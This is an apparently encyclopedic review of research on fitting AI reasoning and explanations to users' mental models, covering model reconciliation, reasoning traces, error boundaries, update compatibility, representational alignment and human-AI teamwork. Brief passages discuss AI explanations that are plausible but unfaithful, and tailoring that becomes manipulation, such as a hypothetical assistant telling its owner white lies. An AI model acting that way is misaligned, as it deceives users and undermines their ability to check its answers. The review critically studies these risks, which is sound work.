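# Fitting AI reasoning and its presentation to users' mental models

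## What a mental model is and how an AI system can be fitted to it

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why, which they use to predict what it will do. People have mental models of thermostats, colleagues and the tax office. Anyone who uses an AI system for more than a few days also has some idea of what it is good at, what it takes into account and when it tends to go wrong. Researchers have tried to fit AI systems to these mental models by training the systems to reason more like people, training them to write out their reasoning so that people can read it, and rewording or redrawing that reasoning in terms a particular user already knows. It is unclear whether making a system feel familiar helps people use it well or only makes them more likely to believe it.

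The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Donald Norman, a psychologist who writes about design, applied the idea to everyday machines, and his account carries over to AI with few changes.

### Norman's account

Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) describes a conceptual model as a simplified explanation of how something works, which doesn't have to be complete or even accurate as long as it is useful. A mental model is the version in the user's head. One example is the computer desktop, which shows files and folders on the screen. Someone who has used a filing cabinet knows roughly how to put a document in a folder and find it there later. The computer has no folders inside it, but the designers borrowed the familiar idea because it leads people to the right actions. Norman's 1986 chapter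 *Cognitive Engineering* had already cited the "office desk" of the Xerox Star, the Apple Lisa and the Macintosh as a case where the user's model matches the designer's.

The borrowed idea stops helping in situations it does not cover. People assume an email they see on their laptop is stored there, though it may be on a server far away. They don't need to know this until the connection drops. Then the text is still on the screen, but they cannot save it or fetch anything new, and the idea of files and folders does not explain why. Norman thinks this is generally when a good model becomes useful. People can use a working device by following memorised steps, but they need a model when they try something unfamiliar or when something breaks. There is also no single user's model to design for. Drivers, mechanics and engineers all have different ideas of how an electric car recovers energy when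 it brakes, and one person can hold two conflicting ideas.

Norman's best-known example of bad design is his old refrigerator. It had one thermostat and one cooling unit, but its two dials, one labelled for the freezer and the other for the fresh-food compartment, suggested two independent cooling systems. One dial set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either dial changed both temperatures. The manual told owners to wait 24 hours after every adjustment before judging the result. Norman uses the term "system image" for everything that could help an owner work out how the product operates, including its appearance, manual and advertising, and experience with similar products. The designer and the user each have their own model of the product, and the designer can influence the user's model only through the system image.

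When the system image leaves out the reasons for something, people supply their own. Norman's essay *Design as Communication* calls human beings "explanation machines", who make up a story for whatever they experience and are likely to get it wrong when they have little information. For example, a user can see that a greyed-out menu command is unavailable, but not why or what would make it available again.

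Norman wrote in the 1986 chapter that a consistent model is easy to convey when a tool has one task and one kind of user, as a spreadsheet for accountants does, but that doing so for a general-purpose system is complex and perhaps impossible. This difficulty applies to AI chatbots, which are among the most general-purpose tools because they can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions.

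### Changing the system, the person's model or the display

An essay on the website Essence of Software disputes Norman's reading of the refrigerator. If a false model were the problem, new labels would fix it. Labeling the dials "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would arguably be accurate, but it wouldn't help the owner, because the mechanism still wouldn't offer the control the owner wants. With a thermostat, the mechanism is fine and the user's model is the problem. Many people turn the dial to maximum in a cold room because they believe the heating will then work faster, when the dial only sets the temperature at which the heating switches off. Someone who learns this uses the thermostat better at once. So before trying to fix a mismatch between a person and a machine, it helps to know whether the problem is the person's model or the mechanism.

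*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) makes a similar distinction for AI, between the system's actual model and a person's model of the system. The actual model is the goals and capabilities the system plans from. The person's model is what they take those goals and capabilities to be. When the two differ, behaviour that is sensible given the actual model can look like a mistake to the person.

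Kambhampati's example is a search-and-rescue robot that reports to a commander who is not at the scene. Both start with the same map. The robot then finds that debris blocks the shortest route, which the commander expects it to take. It can clear the debris and go that way. This makes its behaviour explicable, and explicability is how closely a system's behaviour matches what the user's mental model predicts. The commander sees nothing odd, but clearing the debris takes time. Alternatively, the robot can take the route that is now best and explain that the expected one is blocked. Kambhampati treats explanation as model reconciliation, which means correcting the parts of the user's mental model that make a decision look wrong. The robot only has to report the blockage, not send its whole map, and finding the smallest sufficient correction is a search problem. The robot can also combine the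 two approaches by accepting a somewhat worse route that needs less explaining.

Changing a language model mostly means training it. A developer can aim for representational alignment, which is how closely the similarities between things in the model's internal representations match the similarities people see. For example, people judge a wolf to be more like a dog than like a wardrobe, and an aligned model would also represent the wolf as more similar to the dog. Or the developer can aim for legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning. Training for legibility may make a model less accurate, and this loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Roboticists use the word "legible" differently. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call a robot's behaviour legible when an onlooker can tell the robot's goal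 from it.

A third possibility is to change only the wording or the display. The robot takes the same detour and reports the same fact, but the commander sees a red cross on a map instead of a line of text. Two proposals for language models work this way. *ReTrace* (2025) turns a model's written reasoning into an interactive visualisation. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises current reasoning text for suiting the model's performance rather than the reader's comprehension, and proposes to break it into steps, each containing everything a reader needs to check it. Neither has to change how the model reaches an answer. Only a test on users can show whether their mental models improve.

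Wording can also vary from one user to the next. As Sreedharan and colleagues point out, a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. A user-aligned explanation also stresses the criteria the user already applies. If a user always asks about the commute, the system explains its recommendation of a flat by mentioning the commute first, even if the price contributed more to the flat's top ranking. This is close to the opposite of model reconciliation, because it works with the user's existing ideas without correcting any mistakes in them.

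### Reasoning models and the texts they produce

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that generates working before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, this working can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's equivalent page for the Claude models, the model uses it to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the ones that fail. In the page's example, the model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the displayed working, it divides the larger number by the smaller, then keeps dividing the last divisor by the remainder. The remainders are 147, 21 and 0, so the model reaches the answer, 21, before it starts its response.

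The reasoning trace is the text a language model generates before its final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents the trace as a sequence of sentences, separated from the answer by special markers in the output.

Users of the leading commercial systems rarely see the raw reasoning trace. They may instead see a reasoning summary, a shorter version of the trace written for them. At Anthropic, a different model from the one answering the question writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw trace. On Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers get no reasoning text unless they ask for the summary. OpenAI's page, which dates from the GPT-5.5 generation, describes a similar arrangement in which raw reasoning is unavailable and summaries are provided on request.

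A post-hoc explanation is an account written after the answer to justify or explain it. A user who asks a chatbot why it gave a certain answer usually gets one. It need not draw on the trace, or even come from the model that gave the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people all three kinds of text in one experiment. The answers and traces came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose raw traces anyone can read. GPT-4o-mini condensed the traces into summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations of R1's answers.

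Reasoning traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations all appear on a screen as fluent reasoning next to an answer, so it is important to distinguish their faithfulness from their plausibility. Faithfulness, which some researchers call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A summary can omit the step that mattered, and a post-hoc explanation can be a good argument for an answer the model reached some other way. A trace comes before the answer, but that does not make it faithful, so researchers have to test for faithfulness.

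### What counts as success

Whether fitting a system to its users works depends a good deal on how you measure it. Stated preference is which version people say they like or would choose. Felt understanding is how well they say they understand the system, usually on a rating scale. Both are self-reports and easy to collect.

The remaining measures test whether people's judgments about the system are correct. In forward simulation, a person predicts what the system will output for a new input. This comes closest to testing a mental model directly, because people use mental models to predict what a system will do. In error detection, a person has to notice when the system's answer is wrong. A person can be good at one and not the other. An experienced user may predict a system's answer exactly without realising that it is mistaken, and a chemist can spot a wrong answer about chemistry without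 knowing how the system produced it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-trust means accepting answers more readily than their accuracy warrants. Measuring either takes some care because, as Palod and colleagues note, someone who rejects every answer catches every error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer will also seem discerning if the system is nearly always right. Palod and colleagues therefore gave each participant four correct and four incorrect answers.

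Self-reports are a poor substitute for these tests. *Trust Me on This* (2026) studied systems that retrieve documents before they respond. Participants saw pairs of responses, one objectively better than the other, and did not always trust the better one more.

An invented case shows how far the measures can diverge. Every Friday, an AI system recommends how much flour Ines should order for her bakery. It takes last week's sales and adds a tenth. A second model then uses the figure, the weather forecast and a calendar to write a short explanation in terms Ines uses herself: the weather, the school holidays and the Saturday market. She prefers this to the bare figure and rates her understanding of the system at six out of seven. A researcher describes ten coming weeks to her and asks her to predict each recommendation. She guesses high for market weeks and low for wet ones, and gets two right.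 In four of the ten weeks, the recommendation is badly off. Ines orders whatever the system recommends, so she accepts the six good recommendations but catches none of the four errors.

The case for fitting an AI system to its users is that they will form a mental model of it anyway, from whatever it shows them, and should find it easier to predict, check and correct if they can follow its reasoning in familiar terms. There are three main objections. The displayed reasoning may not be the real reasoning. It may make people trust the system too much, so that they accept wrong answers along with right ones. And tailoring may become manipulation, since a system that knows what a person believes can use that knowledge to mislead them. Kambhampati raised this last worry about his own method, which can move a person's model toward something false as well as toward the truth. He imagined a personal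 assistant that tells its owner white lies to get them to eat better.

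## How people learn to predict an AI system, and what that is worth

People have expectations of an AI system before they first use it, usually based on their experience with other things. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) argues that people get their ideas about language models from older, predictable technology and from working with other people, and that both are misleading. A language model may be superhuman at one task and then fail at another for no visible reason, which older technology and human colleagues rarely do.

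People's first expectations of a system are hard to change. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, describe an earlier study of a system that predicted when office workers were available. When the system contradicted what people believed about it, they often tried to fit the evidence into their existing mental model. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, add that over the six weeks of that study, explanations cleared up some misconceptions but did not much change the overall structure of people's models.

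### Learning where a system errs

People deciding whether to take a system's advice benefit most from knowing when that advice is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A doctor who knows that a program misjudges older patients with high blood pressure can overrule it for those patients and rely on it for the rest.

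The researchers studied how people learn an error boundary by having online workers play a game. The workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. The right answers were random, so nobody could get better at spotting defects. A worker who accepted Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. To do well, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

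On average, the workers did learn. One worker's Marvin erred on small circles. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to overrule it on those, she got a small red one wrong again, and only then worked out that the colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

Some error boundaries were much harder to learn than others. Workers earned less when it took two rules to describe Marvin's errors (say, red squares and small circles) than when one was enough, and they generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Workers still improved when Marvin's errors were partly random, occurring on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others. But when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers making the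 best choice stayed close to half. These results may overstate how well people learn, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, and some of those workers may have been trying. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error, so there are few other results to compare these with.

### When an update moves the errors

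What people learn about a system's errors can go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the program, which was 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor has no way of knowing this, so she may make worse decisions than before, even though the new program is more accurate overall.

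The researchers tested this with the same game. An update halfway through the 150 rounds raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. For example, a Marvin that used to err on all blue squares now erred only on small ones. These workers did better than those who got no update. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. These workers did worse than those who got no update, even though their Marvin was more accurate.

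The payoffs help to explain this. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per object when Marvin is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update earns that worker about 15 cents more, but accepting a single new error costs 16 cents. The researchers set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes decisions. With a lower penalty, the extra accuracy would matter more.

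They also measured how often ordinary retraining causes this problem. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, so a score of 1 means no new errors. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then new ones on 5,000. The lowest score was 0.40, for predicting deaths in hospital. The new classifier was better overall there, but it got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right. The other scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.76.

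Bansal and colleagues propose training an update to minimise L + λD instead of the usual loss L. L penalises all errors. D applies the same penalty again, but only to examples the old version got right, and λ sets how much weight these new errors get. In their simulations, an update could become noticeably more compatible with the old version before losing much accuracy.

### Generalising from a few answers

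Marvin's workers saw the same few kinds of object repeatedly, but people who use a language model may ask about a contract and then a rash, so they have to guess from a few answers how it will do on very different questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the pattern in these guesses the human generalization function.

People's predictions about a model matter because they affect what people use it for. A benchmark tests every model on the same questions. In real use, a model's performance is the sum over all questions x of h(x) × t(x), where t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x) is the share of people's questions to that model that are x, which depends partly on their beliefs about the model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do all arithmetic. The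 first can do nothing else, and its user soon realises this and only gives it arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees some good answers, concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If the questions are evenly split, a third of the second model's answers are wrong, although it can do everything the first can and more.

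To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs where it would. People's changes of mind were fairly predictable from the text of the questions.

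The researchers then used these predictions to estimate how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences. When the consequences were serious, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident about the rest. The researchers calculated these results from predicted beliefs and did not observe people using the models. The models are several generations old, and current ones get far more of these questions right. But the argument depends on where the remaining errors are, and according to Saßmannshausen and Wagener, they are still in places people don't expect.

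*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers, who have to test their systems anyway, tell users how the system performs on particular groups of cases, so that users don't have to find all this out for themselves. Marvin's developers could have done this with one sentence about small circles.

### What explanations add

Explanations could also save people some trial and error. Kulesza and colleagues studied how much an explanation should contain, and distinguished its soundness (how truthful each part is) from its completeness (how much of the system it covers). Replacing the real calculation with a simpler one makes an explanation less sound, and leaving out half of it makes the explanation less complete.

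They built a music recommender that started from five artists the participant had named, found people with similar taste among about 200,000 listeners, and picked other artists those people played. Then 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on which songs the participant would like. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight of the resulting songs and got explanations on paper. The most sound explanations showed a sample of the real trees, and the least sound replaced all 100 with a single test on one feature. The most complete explanations showed all 15 of the similar listeners the recommender used and a flow chart of the whole process, while the least complete showed five listeners and no flow chart.

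The researchers scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10 by counting the correct and incorrect things they said about the recommender. They expected medium soundness and medium completeness to work best, but most people given that combination scored near the bottom. Three of the top four scores came from people whose explanations were as sound and as complete as possible. Soundness alone didn't help, and people who saw the real trees but little else had some of the worst models, perhaps because they focused on the trees.

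Oversimplifying had drawbacks too. The three lowest ratings for trust in the explanations came from people who got the single test, one of whom couldn't understand why the sheet kept going back to loudness. Kulesza and colleagues report that these people also found the task more mentally demanding. Yet the same group, whose explanations were otherwise complete, gave them the highest ratings for being worth the effort to read. With only four or five people per group, these results are tentative, but they suggest that people notice when an explanation is too simple to be true.

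Even the best explanations didn't remove people's prior expectations. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one of the sheets listed everything it used. One woman read that sheet several times and then asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account. Participants with better mental models of the recommender were also slightly less satisfied with the songs.

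Anderson and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 124 people who had never taken an AI course watched an AI agent play a simple game. The agent controlled a tank and had to choose which of four objects to attack. For each option, it estimated how many points it would eventually gain or lose from each of six sources, such as destroying enemy forts or damaging friendly ones, and it chose the option with the highest total. One group saw these estimates as reward bars. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight whatever affects the agent's estimates most. The software makes these maps by altering one object at a time, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the estimate changes. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

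Participants predicted what the agent would attack at each of 14 decisions, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how it worked. People who had seen both the reward bars and the saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. The reward bars seem to have helped more than the saliency maps, whose effect was not statistically significant, but people learned different things from each. The agent expected to lose points for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, an expectation left over from its random moves in training. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed, and ten of them had seen the saliency maps.

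The explanations helped people's predictions much less. No group predicted best throughout, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. At three decisions, people who saw both explanations predicted worst and people who saw neither predicted best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One participant who saw no explanations predicted this for that reason, while one who saw both also considered the agent's own health and got it wrong. The reward bars helped at three decisions involving enemy tanks, which the agent ignored whenever it had another enemy to attack. But people who saw the bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only the saliency maps.

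### How people use the explanations they get

Explanations help less than designers hope, partly because people use them in unexpected ways or not at all. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI system would classify something, such as a wine as high or low quality (a task called forward simulation). In some sessions, the students saw no explanation. In others, they saw either importance scores, which show how much each attribute, such as alcohol or acidity, mattered, or attribution scores, which also show which classification each attribute favoured.

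With attribution scores, all the students used roughly the same method, adding up the bars on each side and choosing the bigger total. Students' approaches varied more with importance scores. Some filled in the missing directions from memory and then added up the scores. Some looked at the attributes with the highest scores and tried to remember similar wines. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the wine's actual alcohol or acidity, which doesn't work because how much an attribute matters depends on its value. Others gave up on the scores and, like people without explanations, picked a few attributes that seemed to matter and ignored the rest.

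The researchers then tested 335 people online and inferred each person's strategy by finding the one that best fitted their answers. When importance scores were on the screen, adding up was the most common strategy (37–39% of sessions, depending on the dataset) and the most accurate. But in 22–35% of sessions, people seemed to ignore the scores.

People who can see attribution scores may predict well just by adding them up, without learning much about the system. But people who had trained with either kind of score generally still did better after the scores were removed than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something that lasted. Many who had trained with attribution scores, however, stopped adding up when they could no longer see them.

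The same researchers compared two other formats in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), with 340 participants. Rules are a decision tree that people follow from test to test (if alcohol is above 11, check the acidity, and so on). Weights are numbers that people multiply by each attribute before adding up the results. Neither format was better overall. When people predicted whether the AI would classify a mushroom as edible or poisonous, those who could see rules were right 78.7% of the time and those who could see weights 65.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. But without the rules in front of them, people's accuracy fell to 63.9%. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on the screen, and for wine they were more accurate than people who had learned rules (72.3% versus 63.9%). In the think-aloud sessions, some people had skipped the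 multiplication and just remembered which way each attribute pushed the result, which is a cruder model than a decision tree but easier to remember.

Participants also had to change one attribute so that the AI would change its answer, which was harder. For wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimate that people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, which was quick but seldom worked. So someone who can predict that a bank's system will refuse a loan may not know what would get it approved.

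Ordinary users would probably do worse than these participants, because the researchers screened out people who didn't understand the display. This excluded a third of the volunteers from the online test in *CoAX* and nearly half from the comparison of rules and weights.

### When a better mental model improves use

Some evidence suggests that people who understand a system better also use it better. Workers using Marvin earned more as they learned when to overrule it. In an earlier study by Kulesza and colleagues, a human instructor explained a recommender to people, and those whose mental models improved got better at controlling it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe than drivers who only know how to operate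 it.

Rismani and colleagues expected to find the same with an AI writing assistant. They showed 48 people with little experience of such tools one of two videos. The first covered only how to use the assistant, and the second also explained how it works. The participants then wrote a cover letter under time pressure, while the assistant occasionally suggested text containing spelling and grammar mistakes that the researchers had planted. People who had seen the second video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. The results of an eight-person pilot had suggested the opposite.

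The researchers suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant trusted it too much. It may also matter that the mistakes were artificial. Knowing how cruise control works often helps a driver predict when it will fail, but knowing how a language model produces text would not lead anyone to expect planted spelling mistakes, and might even make them seem less likely.

A more accurate mental model therefore seems to improve use mainly when it helps people predict where the system goes wrong. The errors have to follow a pattern that is simple enough to learn and stays the same when the system is updated. People also need a better option than accepting the system's answer. The workers who used Marvin could press a button that was always right, but few people have that option in real life.

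It is hard to say whether people would do better with more time, because most of these experiments lasted two hours or less. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) argues that research usually treats the people who receive AI advice as static, when using AI can change how they think about the problem itself. But some users clearly have better conditions for learning than others. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to summarise the same kind of report, and checks the summaries, has a fair chance of learning where it makes mistakes, while someone who asks it about everything sees too few errors of any one kind to learn from them.

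## Training AI systems to think and act more like people

The people in these experiments had to learn each system from scratch, and explanations helped only a little. A developer could instead make the system think and act more like a person. Everyone has years of practice at guessing what other people will do, so such a system might need much less explaining.

Researchers use "human-like" in at least three senses. A system's internal representations can group things the way people do, its behaviour can resemble people's in both choices and mistakes, and its reasoning text can sound like a person thinking. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which surveys ways of training language models on written reasoning, mostly uses the third sense. The features it counts as human-like include making a plan, trying several solutions and going back to correct an earlier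 step.

A system can have any one of these properties without the others. A developer could train a chess engine to write commentary like a nervous beginner's without changing any of its moves. Researchers have also found models that sort pictures into the same groups as people do but for different reasons, and models that win a game as often as people do but play it differently.

### Measuring whether a model groups things as people do

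Psychologists often study similarity with an odd-one-out task, in which they show someone three pictures and ask which one doesn't belong. The answer reveals which two the person finds most alike. Researchers can also use this task with vision models. A vision model turns each image into a long list of numbers, so researchers can calculate which two lists are most similar and treat the remaining image as the model's choice. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background.

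*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) defines representational alignment as the percentage of "is x closer to y than to z?" questions on which a model and people agree.

A model can make the same choices as people for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4.7 million odd-one-out choices made by people and 20 million made by an image classifier to find which properties of the objects best explained each set. It found 68 properties for people and 70 for the classifier, and many of them looked similar. But people relied mostly on what things are, such as whether they are food, while the classifier relied much more on how things look, such as whether they are round or green. Someone who groups an apple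 with a tomato because both are food will agree with a model that groups them because both are round and red, but only the model would also group the apple with a red ball.

### When more alignment helps

More alignment doesn't always make a better model either. Sucholutsky and Griffiths studied few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new category from a handful of examples. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by answering similarity questions. If the two see similarity differently, some of the answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. When the probability of a wrong answer is ε, each answer carries this many bits of useful information:

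1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If ε is 0, every answer carries a full bit. If it is 0.1, an answer carries about half a bit, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At 0.5, the answers carry no information. Above 0.5 they become useful again, because a student who knows that most of the answers are reversed can correct for it. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation, with students at very high or very low alignment learning faster than those in the middle.

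Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern when they compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The most aligned models learned best from a few examples, and the least aligned generally did better than those in the middle. The order was the same on photographs chosen because they fool most image classifiers. The five models that agreed most with the human judgments identified 45% of these photographs, the five that agreed least identified 30%, and the five closest to the average identified 18%. Making a poorly aligned model slightly more human-like could therefore make it worse.

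The theory may not be the right explanation for the pattern. It puts the worst point at 50% agreement, but the statistical test measured how far each model was from the average model. The models also differed in design, size and training, all of which can affect learning. Alignment accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how well models learned from a single example, and it mattered less for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures used to measure it.

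Changing one model's alignment and retesting it gives clearer evidence. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this with several vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They worked with the same 4.7 million human choices, but these covered only 1,854 images, and a large model trained directly on so few images tends to memorise them and lose other skills. So they left one vision model unchanged and trained a small add-on to make its similarity judgments match people's, including how unsure people were likely to be. They then used this "teacher" to judge ten million sets of three images from a much larger collection, and trained the other models on its judgments.

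The models changed most on questions about broad categories, such as animals and vehicles. Before training, one image classifier agreed with the majority of people on 36% of these questions, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, it agreed on 66%, slightly more than people agree with one another. It had placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour or texture, and now placed them near other animals. The retrained models also tended to be less certain about questions that people took longer to answer.

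The retrained models also improved at ordinary tasks. In 32 of 40 tests, they became better at classifying images from one example of each category, and their accuracy on photographs that fool most classifiers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So at least for these models, moving towards human judgments didn't involve a trade-off with accuracy. The tests did not measure whether users could predict the models' mistakes, which a better mental model would require.

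The method also uses the same measure of similarity for all people and contexts. As Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge, people from different cultures may group things differently, and the same person's judgment depends on context. For example, someone might group a candle with a torch during a power cut but with a cake at a birthday party. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem of context.

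### Shared concepts and shared values

Some researchers want AI systems to have human-like representations more for the sake of shared values than for accuracy. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems have to share concepts before they can share values. A young child who believes that a taller glass always holds more juice will struggle to agree with an adult on a fair way to divide it, even if both want to be fair. People and AI systems can also use the same words without sharing concepts. For example, one image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs, so it could label many pictures correctly without having the concept of a wolf.

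*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, makes the argument more exact. In its example, Alice wants a coffee and much prefers the bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can only reach by cutting through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the way concludes that she prefers the fast-food place.

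Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring what people want from what they do, has the same flaw. It estimates P(R | ζ), the probability that someone has preferences R given the path ζ they took, assuming they planned it with an accurate map. Rane and colleagues instead jointly estimate the person's preferences and the map they had in mind, T̃, as P(R, T̃ | ζ). In simulated mazes, when a walker couldn't reach their preferred goal without shortcuts they didn't know about, the standard method assigned high probability to the wrong preference, while the joint method identified the right one. The 100 people who watched the same walks also considered what the walker knew, and their conclusions were closer to those of the joint method.

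The example shows that an observer needs to know which concepts a person is using, but not that it has to think in them. The observer who understands Alice has a better map than she does and knows where hers differs. This is a reason to give AI systems an accurate model of people, which is different from making them resemble people.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives more direct support for making AI systems resemble people. If a household robot steals some candy and its owner objects, the robot should avoid similar acts without trying each one first. Which acts it treats as similar depends on its representations. The researchers gave simulated agents fixed similarity judgments taken from various language models, then let them learn from feedback which actions people approved of. Agents with more human-like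 similarity judgments learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions while learning. The researchers call this similarity to human judgments helpful but not sufficient. An agent may classify lying as similar to cheating without avoiding either.

### Playing alongside people

Researchers can use cooperative games to test an AI system with human partners. Developers often train a game-playing agent against copies of itself. This works well for competitive games, because an agent that expects a perfect opponent benefits when a human opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts the agent too. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent makes a move that would earn the team 8 points if its partner responded perfectly, but the partner doesn't and the team gets 1 point.

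They tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it as often as they can before time runs out. For each kitchen layout, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people and trained a model to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to cook alongside this model. For comparison, they also tested the imitation model and agents trained only with other AI agents as partners.

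**Team scores in Overcooked.** The agents trained with other agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a simulated person, which the researchers had built from a separate set of human games. The agent trained with the human model scored much better with this simulated person, and the imitation generally scored in between. In most kitchens, real people also scored higher with the agent trained with the human model than with those trained with other agents, though the advantage was smaller and only sometimes statistically significant.

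The best partner had learned what people do and how to work around it, rather than copying them. Carroll and colleagues attribute most of its advantage to the way it adapted to its partner. The quality of the human model also mattered, because a planning algorithm that relied on an inaccurate model could get stuck and so do worse than an algorithm that assumed a perfect partner.

Coordination is even harder in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. Agents that train together tend to invent private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. Other AI agents don't guess such codes either. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that agents from different training runs and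 methods scored barely more than zero when they played together.

The maximum team score in Hanabi is 25. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that agents following hand-written rules based on human conventions had averaged at most 15 with human partners. Pairs of people on one online platform averaged 17, although regular players there may be better than the people who tested the agents.

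**Preferences in Hanabi.** According to the same paper, people regarded rule-based agents as better teammates, even though agents that learned the game by themselves had become slightly stronger. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) examined preferences in more detail, with 241 people and eight agents. A team's score only weakly predicted how much people liked the agent. Better predictors were how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with unfamiliar AI agents, and how often it made obviously good or bad moves. Throwing away a card that the agent knows it can play, for example, is an obviously bad move.

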